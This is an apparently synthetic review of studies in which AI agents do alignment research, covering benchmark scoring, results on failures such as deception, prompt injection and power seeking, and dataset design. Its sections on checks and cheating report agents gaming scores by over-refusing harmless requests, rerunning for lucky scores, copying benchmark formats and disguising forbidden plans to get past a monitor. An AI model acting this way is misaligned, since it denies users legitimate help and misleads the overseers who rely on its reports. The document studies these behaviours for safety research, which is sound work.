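closed = (*S* − *B*) / (1 − *B*)

Here *B* is the untrained model's score and *S* is its score after training. A method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 0.3 / 0.4 = 75% of the gap. This measure resembles PGR, but its ceiling is a perfect score, so nobody has to train a second copy of the model on correct answers.

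The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. With three benchmarks, that means multiplying the three shares and taking the cube root.

| Shares closed on three benchmarks | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 0% | 60% | 0% |
| 90%, 90%, 1% | 60% | 20% |
| 40%, 40%, 40% | 40% | 40% |

In the first row, multiplying by zero cancels the progress on the other two benchmarks. A method that worsens results on any benchmark also scores zero. An agent therefore can't score well by improving results on only the easiest benchmarks.

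Scoring by geometric mean made a large difference for sycophancy, the habit of giving in to a user's opinion. The winning method closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another, but its overall score was only 26%, which implies that it closed about 8% on the third. An ordinary average would have been about 36%.

### Results for each failure

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The human column below includes ideas that failed the capability checks. The team repeated the method on a larger model, and the last column gives that model's size relative to the original.

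| Failure | What the model does wrong | Best AAR method | Best human idea | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 0% | 2× |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% | 68% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% | 15% | 2× |
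| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 10% | 1.8× |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 0% | 2× |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% | None submitted | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 23% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | None submitted | 2.7× |
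| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | None submitted | 2× |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's belief instead of telling the truth | 26% | 12% | 2× |

On the hidden benchmarks, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. For each failure, the team then chose the leading method with the best hidden score for further tests. Because the team used the hidden scores to choose the methods, those scores were no longer a fair test of them. The stronger evidence comes from Petri, the AI auditor, which was not used in the selection. In Petri's conversations of one, three and five turns, the trained models behaved better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison.

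The gains also held when the team repeated the training on larger models, some from a different model family. This is broader evidence than the weak-to-strong experiment provided, because that experiment used the same two small models for all three subjects. But the largest model in this test had only 14 billion parameters.

A high benchmark score didn't always mean a large improvement in Petri, which rates behaviour from 1 (best) to 10. For prompt injection, the winning method lowered the three-turn rating from 8.7 to 2.1, about 86% of the possible improvement. For deception, it lowered the rating only from 7.5 to 5.7, or about 28%, although the two benchmark scores were nearly equal (79% and 82%).

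For both failures, a method from the middle of the ranking did about as well in Petri as the winner. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may have stopped providing useful guidance by that point. They also say that the small models may have been close to their limit, or that results in Petri may have kept improving steadily but too slowly to detect with four methods per failure. If the first explanation is right, another good benchmark would help more than another day of searching.

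### What the capability checks missed

The capability checks were fairly lenient. They rejected a method only if the trained model was clearly worse than the untrained one, which at this sample size meant a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be noise, but if the ten results were independent and training had no real effect, all ten would fall in only about one in 1,000 studies.

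In the August version of the paper, Chen and colleagues wrote that the methods preserve general capability. They now write that the methods "largely" preserve it, and they have limited the title to "well-characterized" failures. Both changes make the claim more accurate.

### Why the agents needed several benchmarks

To test how much the choice of benchmarks mattered, the team gave agents only one prompt injection benchmark to work on. The agents' best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that agents normally also worked on, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so it made the model slightly worse on the second.

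A larger test on jailbreaks gave a similar result. Three teams of eight agents trained and scored a total of 453 methods, with each team working on a different benchmark. Every team made progress on its own benchmark. When the researchers tried each team's best-scoring method on three unseen benchmarks, the average change was close to zero.

With a single benchmark, agents could also raise their scores a lot by making the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. The researchers had added a check for this. On HarmBench, the methods that failed the check closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. One model helped with only 6% of harmless requests.

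The same problem came up when agents worked on ten failures at once in two much larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Twelve agents spent a week on each model, using Petri ratings as the score. A plain geometric mean would have been too strict, because a single unimproved failure would have made the whole score zero. The team instead took the geometric mean over the failures that improved and multiplied it by the share of failures that improved. A method that closes half the gap on one failure and does nothing for the other nine scores 0.1 × 50% = 5%.

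On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best score that passed every check was 21.6. Another method scored 48.0 but failed the check for refusing too many harmless requests, as did 69 of the 73 rejected methods. Without that check, the agents would have reported a score more than twice as high for a less useful model.

Another benchmark for a failure can therefore be valuable even if a good one already exists, as long as it tests the failure in a different way. A check on side effects can be just as valuable.

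### Cheating

The agents in this study had fewer ways to cheat than those in the weak-to-strong experiment. They submitted trained models instead of predictions, so they couldn't work out the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time. After the runs, a monitor based on Claude Sonnet 5 scanned the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the suspicious records in full and confirmed cheating in 39 attempts (2.4%).

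In 26 of the 39 attempts, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In ten, it wrote training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. Some attempts fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun, reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported result.

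The true rate could be higher than 2.4%, because Sonnet 5 is a weaker model than the one that ran the agents, and Opus 4.8 didn't review the attempts that Sonnet 5 had cleared. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, since Opus 4.8 still tends to mention its misbehaviour in its reasoning. The company warns that future models may not do this.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

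The team recruited 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had written a paper about at least one of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures and could spend up to eight hours on each. The team implemented every idea and trained the model with it three times.

The best AAR method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. The agents needed 6.4 hours on average to overtake it (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 10.9). Running five agents for 48 hours cost $960 in model fees, or about $4 per agent per hour, not counting the chips for training. A single human idea that took the full eight hours cost $1,200.

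Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas. The geometric mean makes this a serious disadvantage, since an idea that helps on two benchmarks but slightly worsens a third scores zero. An agent can see which benchmark got worse and fix the problem in its next attempt. All nine human ideas for reward hacking and social bias scored zero, though some might have done well after one revision.

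The AAR result is also the best of about 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. Suppose all methods for deception were equally good, and chance made their scores vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 150 would on average score about 13 points above the true value, and the best of the six human ideas about 6 points above it. Luck would then account for about 7 points of the agents' 14-point lead on deception. Luck of that size couldn't explain the lead on jailbreaks, which was 67% against 10%.

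Anthropic's own summary makes the difference on deception look larger because it compares the average of the agents' best results from several runs (85%) with the average of all six human ideas (20%). The best human idea closed 68%.

That idea and the agents' winning method both train the model on its own honest answers, so that it gives the same answers under pressure. The agents' version added pairs of examples that differ only in whether a statement in the prompt is true, which teaches the model to correct false statements without contradicting everything it reads. The researcher's version concentrated on the prompts where the model had given in to pressure. So on deception, at least, the agents' advantage probably came from testing and refining a method rather than from a fundamentally better idea.

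AI judges also rated the agents' ideas about as novel as the human ones. On a scale of 1 to 100, the winning methods for sycophancy and power seeking scored 39 and 42, compared with 36 and 41 for human ideas. When the team accepted only proposals that a judge considered surprising, the winners' novelty scores rose to 64 and 66. In Petri, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

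### Human ideas as starting points

The team next tested whether human ideas could help agents that were free to improve on them. It launched 30 runs that each started from one researcher's idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents with a human idea had to implement it faithfully before changing it, but could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. Both groups reached similar scores.

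Giving agents a wider range of human ideas didn't help either. In a separate test on jailbreaks, teams of five agents started with one shared human idea, five different ones, or none, with seven runs of each version. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but the difference could have been due to chance.

The five different ideas made the search more varied at first. On the entropy measure that Wen and colleagues also used, these teams started at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams with a shared idea. The advantage was gone after about 20 methods. By the second half, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, roughly the entropy when ten of the last eleven methods belong to the same family.

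This seems to conflict with the weak-to-strong experiment, where broad directions may have added about 0.3 to PGR. There are several possible reasons:

- Every agent in the newer study began by reading a survey of published methods, so even those without a researcher's idea had plenty of human ideas to draw on. Chen and colleagues say for this reason that they tested who should set the direction, not whether human ideas help at all.
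- Many of these failures already have well-known treatments. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one published technique. Agents working on weak-to-strong supervision had less to copy, and without directions they settled on weaker ideas.
- Wen and colleagues ran only one team with directions and one without, so part of the benefit they saw could have been luck.

The newer result comes from many more runs. It is good evidence that agents don't need a researcher to choose the method for a familiar, well-measured failure, but much weaker evidence that this holds for problems with little published work.

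The choice of method still mattered a great deal. In a test on sycophancy, agents limited to ordinary training on example answers closed 4.5% of the gap, even though they could create any examples they liked. Letting them also train the model to match a frozen copy of itself raised this to 18.7%. Agents with no such restrictions reached 26.4%. These figures come from single runs, but the differences are large. The agents found the better techniques without a researcher pointing them out, though researchers had already published the main ones.

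### When agents build the benchmark

If agents can find their own methods, people may contribute more by building benchmarks. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much human input an agent needs to build a benchmark. The agent, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, had ten rounds to create ten tasks that were valid and difficult for AI systems. The question in Rebuttal Bench is whether a paper's authors have answered a reviewer's criticism. Graveyard Bench tests whether an AI system avoids proposing research ideas that have already failed.

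Claude Opus 5, which took no part in the design, then attempted the finished benchmarks. A lower score means a harder benchmark.

| Benchmark | Human input | Claude Opus 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own choice | None | 98.0 |
| Rebuttal Bench | One sentence | 83.1 |
| Rebuttal Bench | Detailed instructions and selected sources | 65.9 |
| Graveyard Bench | One sentence | 90.7 |
| Graveyard Bench | Detailed instructions and selected sources | 84.4 |

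The benchmark that the agent made alone was too easy to separate strong models. AI reviewers caught serious mistakes. In one draft, the files for a task revealed the answers. In another, the agent cited a textbook chapter but had saved only a university's homepage. For a third benchmark, about hidden bugs in training code, the team split a run after five rounds, and the branch that received human advice ended with harder tasks than the other branch.

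This was a small experiment, with one run for each kind of input. The 98.0 isn't directly comparable with the other scores, because the agent had chosen a different subject. The detailed instructions always came with selected sources, so either could have caused the difference. None of the benchmarks measures alignment, and a harder benchmark isn't necessarily better.

Detailed human input seems to have helped agents build benchmarks but not score well on existing ones, probably because the two tasks differ in the quality of their feedback. An agent with a good benchmark can find out within an hour or so whether a method works. When an agent is building a benchmark, a low score could mean that the tasks are hard or that they are broken. Li and colleagues expect human input to matter less for building benchmarks as models improve.

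### A trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8

Most of the ten-failure study used a strong model to improve much weaker ones. In future, developers may want a model to align a successor more capable than itself. As an early test of this, the team had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some initial training but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

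To save time, the team let Sonnet 5 create training data but not change the training method. Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten failures together and was scored using Petri ratings. The team rejected any attempt that clearly worsened one of the failures, led the model to refuse more harmless requests, or made it more likely to notice it was being tested.

Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That solution used about 2,400 training examples, and Anthropic describes it as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment training.

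The 65% figure probably overstates how close the new version is to the released model, because Sonnet 5 chose its data to improve these ratings and the team reported the same ratings as the result, without a separate hidden test. The released model's training also had to prepare it for many situations beyond the ten failures, so the efficiency figure compares a narrow fix with a much broader process.

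The trial also provides little evidence about aligning a far more capable successor, because the two models scored nearly the same on Epoch's capabilities index (156 and 158). But it suggests that the approach can work on a model close to the frontier, which the weak-to-strong method failed to do in its one production trial.

### Failures that have no benchmark

Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. They chose these failures partly because of Bowkis and colleagues' warning about tasks on which human judgement is unreliable, so success on them doesn't address that warning. They also didn't test whether the improvements persist through prolonged reinforcement learning on other tasks, or whether the methods harm abilities that the three capability benchmarks don't measure. Researchers at leading AI companies, with more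 time and stronger incentives, might have produced better ideas than the 28 participants. The code and benchmarks are public, but no outside team appears to have published a replication by early December 2026.

Some failures would also take much longer to measure. In the main study, an agent could train a model in half an hour and test it on fixed questions. A failure that appears only after an AI agent has worked on a project for two days would take two days to test for. Five agents with 48 hours could then try only five methods instead of about 150. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment research might fall behind capabilities research for this reason, and suggest training a model to predict which experiments are worth running.

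The most important gap is failures that no benchmark measures. Some are new in the most capable models. Others were too minor to measure in earlier models but could become dangerous in later ones. Still others are so rare that an ordinary test would hardly ever trigger them. The agents have no score to improve for any of these failures. The misbehaviour of OpenAI's model for long tasks was one of them.

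Chen and colleagues propose three ways to narrow the gap. The first is a model that learns from the failures of past AI generations to predict those of the next. The second is better estimation of very rare risks, which is close to ARC's work on low-probability estimation. The third is a tool that turns a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. If that tool worked, agents could start on a new problem with only a handful of well-documented incidents. All three are proposals, so for now people have to notice a new failure and build a way to measure it before AARs can try to fix it.

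## Datasets, research records and written arguments as inputs to AI researchers

An agent can use a benchmark to test whether a method works, but it gets many of its ideas about what to try from papers, notes and arguments that people have written. There is some evidence that this material affects what AI researchers do, but it is less clear that it improves their research.

### Ought's collection of research tasks

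In spring 2022 Ought, a non-profit developing an AI research assistant called Elicit, offered $200 to $2,000 for each good example of a task that AI might do for alignment researchers. The *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks* was partly meant to clarify a disagreement. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano hoped that early AI systems would do useful alignment research, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, thought that any system able to do the important parts would already be dangerous. Ought suspected that the two sides might be imagining different tasks, and wanted concrete ones to argue about. It also hoped to steer language model development towards those tasks.

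Ought required each submission to describe a researcher's situation, what the AI system would receive and what it should return, and to include 2 to 20 worked examples. In one of Ought's own examples, a researcher asks for a new approach to eliciting latent knowledge and then asks how that approach could fail. Contributors suggested tasks such as finding hidden errors in old alignment writing and predicting Yudkowsky's objections to a proposal. Ought preferred tasks that would help alignment more than capabilities, so it rated checking philosophical reasoning about human values above turning rough proposals into code.

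Good examples were hard to write. One contributor tried to list the concepts a reader would need before reading a given paper and found it much harder than expected to decide which concepts mattered and how narrowly to define them.

Ought planned to release the tasks in a standard format under an open licence, and promised a post summarising the results. Neither seems to have appeared. Ought's *Updates* doesn't list them. Ought (2023) announced in September that it had turned Elicit into a separate company, sold its intellectual property and transferred most of its staff. Anyone can still read the submissions in the comments under the original announcement.

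It is therefore hard to say whether such a collection would have helped. Ought had warned that tasks written without trying to automate them at the same time would probably suit language models less well. The format also had no scoring rule, and a sample answer to "suggest a new approach" doesn't help much in judging a different suggestion.

### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Three years later, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, found a way to score some of this work. They focused on conceptual questions, where people make progress mainly by considering arguments. They reasoned that people can often agree on how good an argument is even if they disagree about its conclusion. For instance, a supporter and an opponent of utilitarianism can agree that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness is irrelevant to a version of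 the theory that covers only finite cases.

Each entry in the dataset contains a position, a critique of it and ratings of the critique, from 0 to 1, by at least one expert. The experts rate how central the criticised point is, how successfully the critique attacks it, and whether the critique is correct, clear, free of irrelevant material and limited to one issue. They also give an overall rating.

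One position claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this critique between 0 and 0.05 because the premise only reports what somebody believes, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critique objects to the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they should. The experts rated that critique between 0.95 and 1.

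The team took many of the positions from books, magazines, blogs and philosophy coursework. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. To find difficult ones, the team had models write many critiques, looked for those its best AI judges disagreed on, and chose the final ones by hand. Each rating took about 5 to 15 minutes when the text was short. By September 2025 the dataset had 951 rated critiques and 1,458 ratings, and by August 2026 it had 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings.

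To test whether experts agree about arguments, four people rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven to eight hours discussing their differences, after which only three large disagreements remained. On a combined measure of all the ratings, each person's ratings differed from the group's final average by an average of 0.08 to 0.13 before the discussion and 0.06 to 0.07 after it. Ratings by GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed by 0.17.

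This is good evidence that careful people can agree on the quality of an argument. *TASTE* similarly found that researchers' judgements of proposals became more reliable after discussion. But the raters were a small group who worked on similar questions, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results.

So far the dataset has mainly served as a benchmark. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) renamed it LMCA and gave it 60% of the weight in an index of how well models reason about conceptual questions. The other 40% comes from tests of decision theory and of whether a model's beliefs are consistent. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. The team loosely expects models to start reaching the ceiling on LMCA around August 2027. If so, LMCA will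 have been useful as a benchmark for about two years.

A model may also be able to score well by recognising the writing style, without understanding the arguments, because the critiques that models wrote are disproportionately weak and the long ones that the team wrote are almost always strong.

### How many ratings are enough

The ratings could also help to train models. In *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, the research organisation Forethought argues that getting AI systems that are good at big-picture strategy and philosophy even three to six months earlier could be very valuable. It expects these skills to lag behind others because developers can't generate correct answers automatically, many of the people who normally rate AI answers may not be good judges, and there is little excellent strategic writing for models to learn from. It suggests collecting judgements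 or examples from people such as philosophy graduate students.

Forethought praised the dataset of rated arguments, but thought training would probably need dozens of times more ratings. If "dozens" means 24, that would be about 35,000 ratings, based on the 2025 total. At ten minutes each, they would take one person about 5,800 hours, or three years of full-time work. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid human researchers, this would cost about $875,000. A large AI company could easily afford that, but most academic groups couldn't.

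A few hundred ratings may already be enough for the narrower purpose of training a model to predict the expert's overall rating of a critique. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that after training on roughly 340 critiques, Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model, closed about half of its gap to Claude Opus 4.8 on critiques it had not seen. In one follow-up, longer training on only 262 critiques cut the model's error from 0.111 to 0.053.

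The improvement came mostly from rejecting very bad critiques. In one test before training, the model scored 29% of the worst AI-written critiques and 10% of the worst human-written ones at 0.9 or higher. After training, it scored none of them that high. It also kept its advantage on reworded critiques, so it had not simply memorised the original wording. It may still rely on superficial features that survive rewording. Rejecting bad critiques is also easier than choosing between two good ones.

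These results are compatible with Forethought's estimate, because training a judge is only the first step. Developers would then have to train another model to write arguments that the judge rates highly. That model might learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of reasoning better, which the team expects to be a major challenge.

Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques in the 2026 version, and more than half of the critiques have only one rating. A judge trained on these ratings would learn Cooper's mistakes as well as her good judgement, and more ratings from her alone would only make it imitate her more closely. Collecting ratings from more people may therefore be more useful than collecting many more from her.

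### When agents lose their written records

The August 2026 study of ten alignment failures provides more direct evidence that AI researchers use written material. The agents depended on it heavily because every attempt began in a fresh session. An agent knew about earlier attempts only from its own notes, a leaderboard and a forum where all five agents posted their results and code.

The agents also had a survey of published research and could add entries to it as they worked. Before they started, four other AI agents had searched the literature and written an entry for each method. Each entry explained the main idea, when the method was likely to work and how to reproduce it, including the training settings.

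Chen and colleagues tested how much these resources mattered by repeating the work on sycophancy with one of them missing.

| What the agents lost | Score with it | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of published research | 29.4% | 20.7% |
| Shared forum | 23.3% | 17.1% |
| Internet access | No detectable loss | |

Agents without the survey could still search the web, but this apparently didn't make up for not having it. An organised summary may therefore help agents more than access to the papers alone. The result supports publishing research in enough detail for others to reproduce it. But because AI systems wrote the survey, the result gives people little reason to write special guides for agents.

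Each score comes from a single run, so the effects could be much smaller than they look. The two scores in the middle column differ by 6.1 points, almost as much as the 6.2 points the agents lost without the forum. If both came from the same complete set-up, variation between runs could explain the whole effect of the forum and much of the effect of the survey. Several runs of each version would settle this with fairly few resources.

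### Influence and lock-in

On both sycophancy and power seeking, the agents mostly followed the approach that dominated the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own answers in which it didn't give in to the user, which built on a method human researchers published in 2023. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another.

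This suggests that published work has a strong influence on agents, but it doesn't show that the influence is bad. An approach may dominate the literature because it works. Agents also changed methods when the evidence was clear. When working on jailbreaks and concealed uncertainty, they first trained models on example answers, then switched to preference optimisation once it did better.

The runs that accepted only novel proposals provide better evidence. Their benchmark scores were at least as good as before, but in Petri the novel method did better only on power seeking. The agents had therefore probably missed a better approach to power seeking by staying close to familiar work. The familiar approach was the better choice for sycophancy, where they had copied the literature even more closely.

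Researchers could measure lock-in directly by giving half of the teams a survey that leaves out the dominant approach. If those teams did at least as well as the rest, the literature had been narrowing the search without improving it. The test would probably underestimate the effect, because the agents' underlying model would already have been trained on many of the papers.

Lock-in is likely to be worse for research without a score. An agent working on sycophancy can try a popular method and find out within hours that it doesn't work, but an agent extending a theory of what it means to have goals may never get such a clear signal. Charbel-Raphaël worries that under Nesov's proposal a flawed agenda could entrench bad ideas, and the lack of a clear signal makes this worry more serious. An agenda should therefore include the best objections to it and a description of what result would show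 that it was wrong.

### Records of failed experiments

Published failures could correct some of this bias, since a survey based only on successes makes every popular method look better than it is. Wehner wanted researchers to publish their failures and notes, and Bowkis and colleagues wanted logs of whole projects.

The best human idea for reducing deception shows how such a record can help. Its author avoided preference optimisation because another team had reported that a model's refusal rate fell from 74% to 33% after that kind of training on a small dataset. The author instead trained the model to imitate its own honest answers, and knew of no comparable failure with that method.

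But preference optimisation worked well enough on power seeking that agents used it in nearly all of their methods. Someone who had read only "preference optimisation fails" would have missed this. A useful record of a failure has to include the model, data and settings, so that a reader can judge whether it is likely to happen elsewhere.

A record of failed experiments saves more when the experiments are expensive to repeat. In the August study, five agents tried about 150 methods in 48 hours, or one for every 1.6 hours of agent time. If a record of past failures had let them skip 15 methods, it would have saved 24 agent-hours, or about $96 in model fees. If a researcher paid $150 an hour took more than 38 minutes to write that record, it would cost more than it saved one team. If each experiment took an agent two days, the same record would save 720 agent-hours and about $2,900, plus the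 computing power. Records of long or expensive failures, and of failures that many teams are likely to repeat, are therefore worth writing first.

Chen and colleagues also used a format that human researchers could copy. Before training a model, each agent wrote a short paper that explained the method and why it should work. The agent couldn't change the paper after seeing the result, so it couldn't revise its explanation to fit. An AI monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the paper left out anything important for reproducing it.

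Some collections are already public. The AI Safety and Alignment Group in Tübingen has released records of AI agents at work, including their attempts to train other models, which are useful for studying how agents behave. StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* has more than 10,000 entries of alignment writing, including course material, under a licence that allows almost any use. A systematic record of what human alignment researchers tried and gave up on would probably be more useful for choosing the next experiment, but neither collection provides one.

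### What to publish and what to hold back

Publishing an artifact makes it easier for agents to find, but can also put it in the training data of the models it is meant to test. Ought tried to prevent this in 2022 by letting contributors list documents that a model should not see. Its own task on eliciting latent knowledge excluded the results of an earlier prize for ideas on that problem, because a model that had read them could repeat an old idea and appear to have come up with it.

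The August study shows that keeping benchmark questions secret doesn't always prevent cheating. The agents had the names of the benchmarks but no examples from them, and Chen and colleagues scored the models on private subsets. But one agent wrote in its reasoning that it would present its training data as generic so that it wouldn't look copied from the categories in IFEval, the instruction-following test. Another wrote that putting a false belief inside the question was exactly how one sycophancy benchmark worked. The agents had probably learned these details from their training data or from published papers. None of the attempts to copy a benchmark's format reached the top three for the failure it targeted, so the damage was small, but a more capable agent might do better.

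The LMCA dataset is available only on request, so Epoch AI can publish models' scores on it but not the dataset. This protects the ratings, but an agent searching the web for training data won't find them. A good compromise would be to publish some of the ratings for anyone to train on and keep the rest for testing. The two parts should contain different positions, because a model could otherwise learn about a test position from the critiques it trained on.

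Safety researchers describe in detail how a model might deceive its developers, recognise a test or avoid a monitor. A model trained on these descriptions could learn the tactics, or learn to expect that AI systems behave this way. Unlike a leaked test, this could make the model itself more dangerous. Developers can check for this effect by training two copies of a model on the same data, adding the safety writing to only one, and auditing both. They should repeat the audit after the usual alignment training, which might remove any difference or only hide it.

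Even if the effect is serious, keeping all such writing private would be a poor solution. Wei Dai wants leaders and their future AI advisers to understand the problems on his list, which they can't do if nobody publishes them. Developers could instead leave the riskiest documents out of general training and give them to research agents only when a task requires them. Agents in the August study used the survey in much this way, reading it while they did the research. This approach might work less well for conceptual research, where a model may need training on many arguments before it can judge a new one.

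Authors can label documents that describe attacks or contain test questions so that developers can filter them out. But a label works only if developers look for it and people who quote the document keep it. For new tests, it is safer to publish only the purpose, the scoring method and a few examples, and to keep the remaining questions offline. Problem statements and arguments, by contrast, are useful only if people and AI systems read them, so authors should normally publish them in full, together with the strongest known objections.
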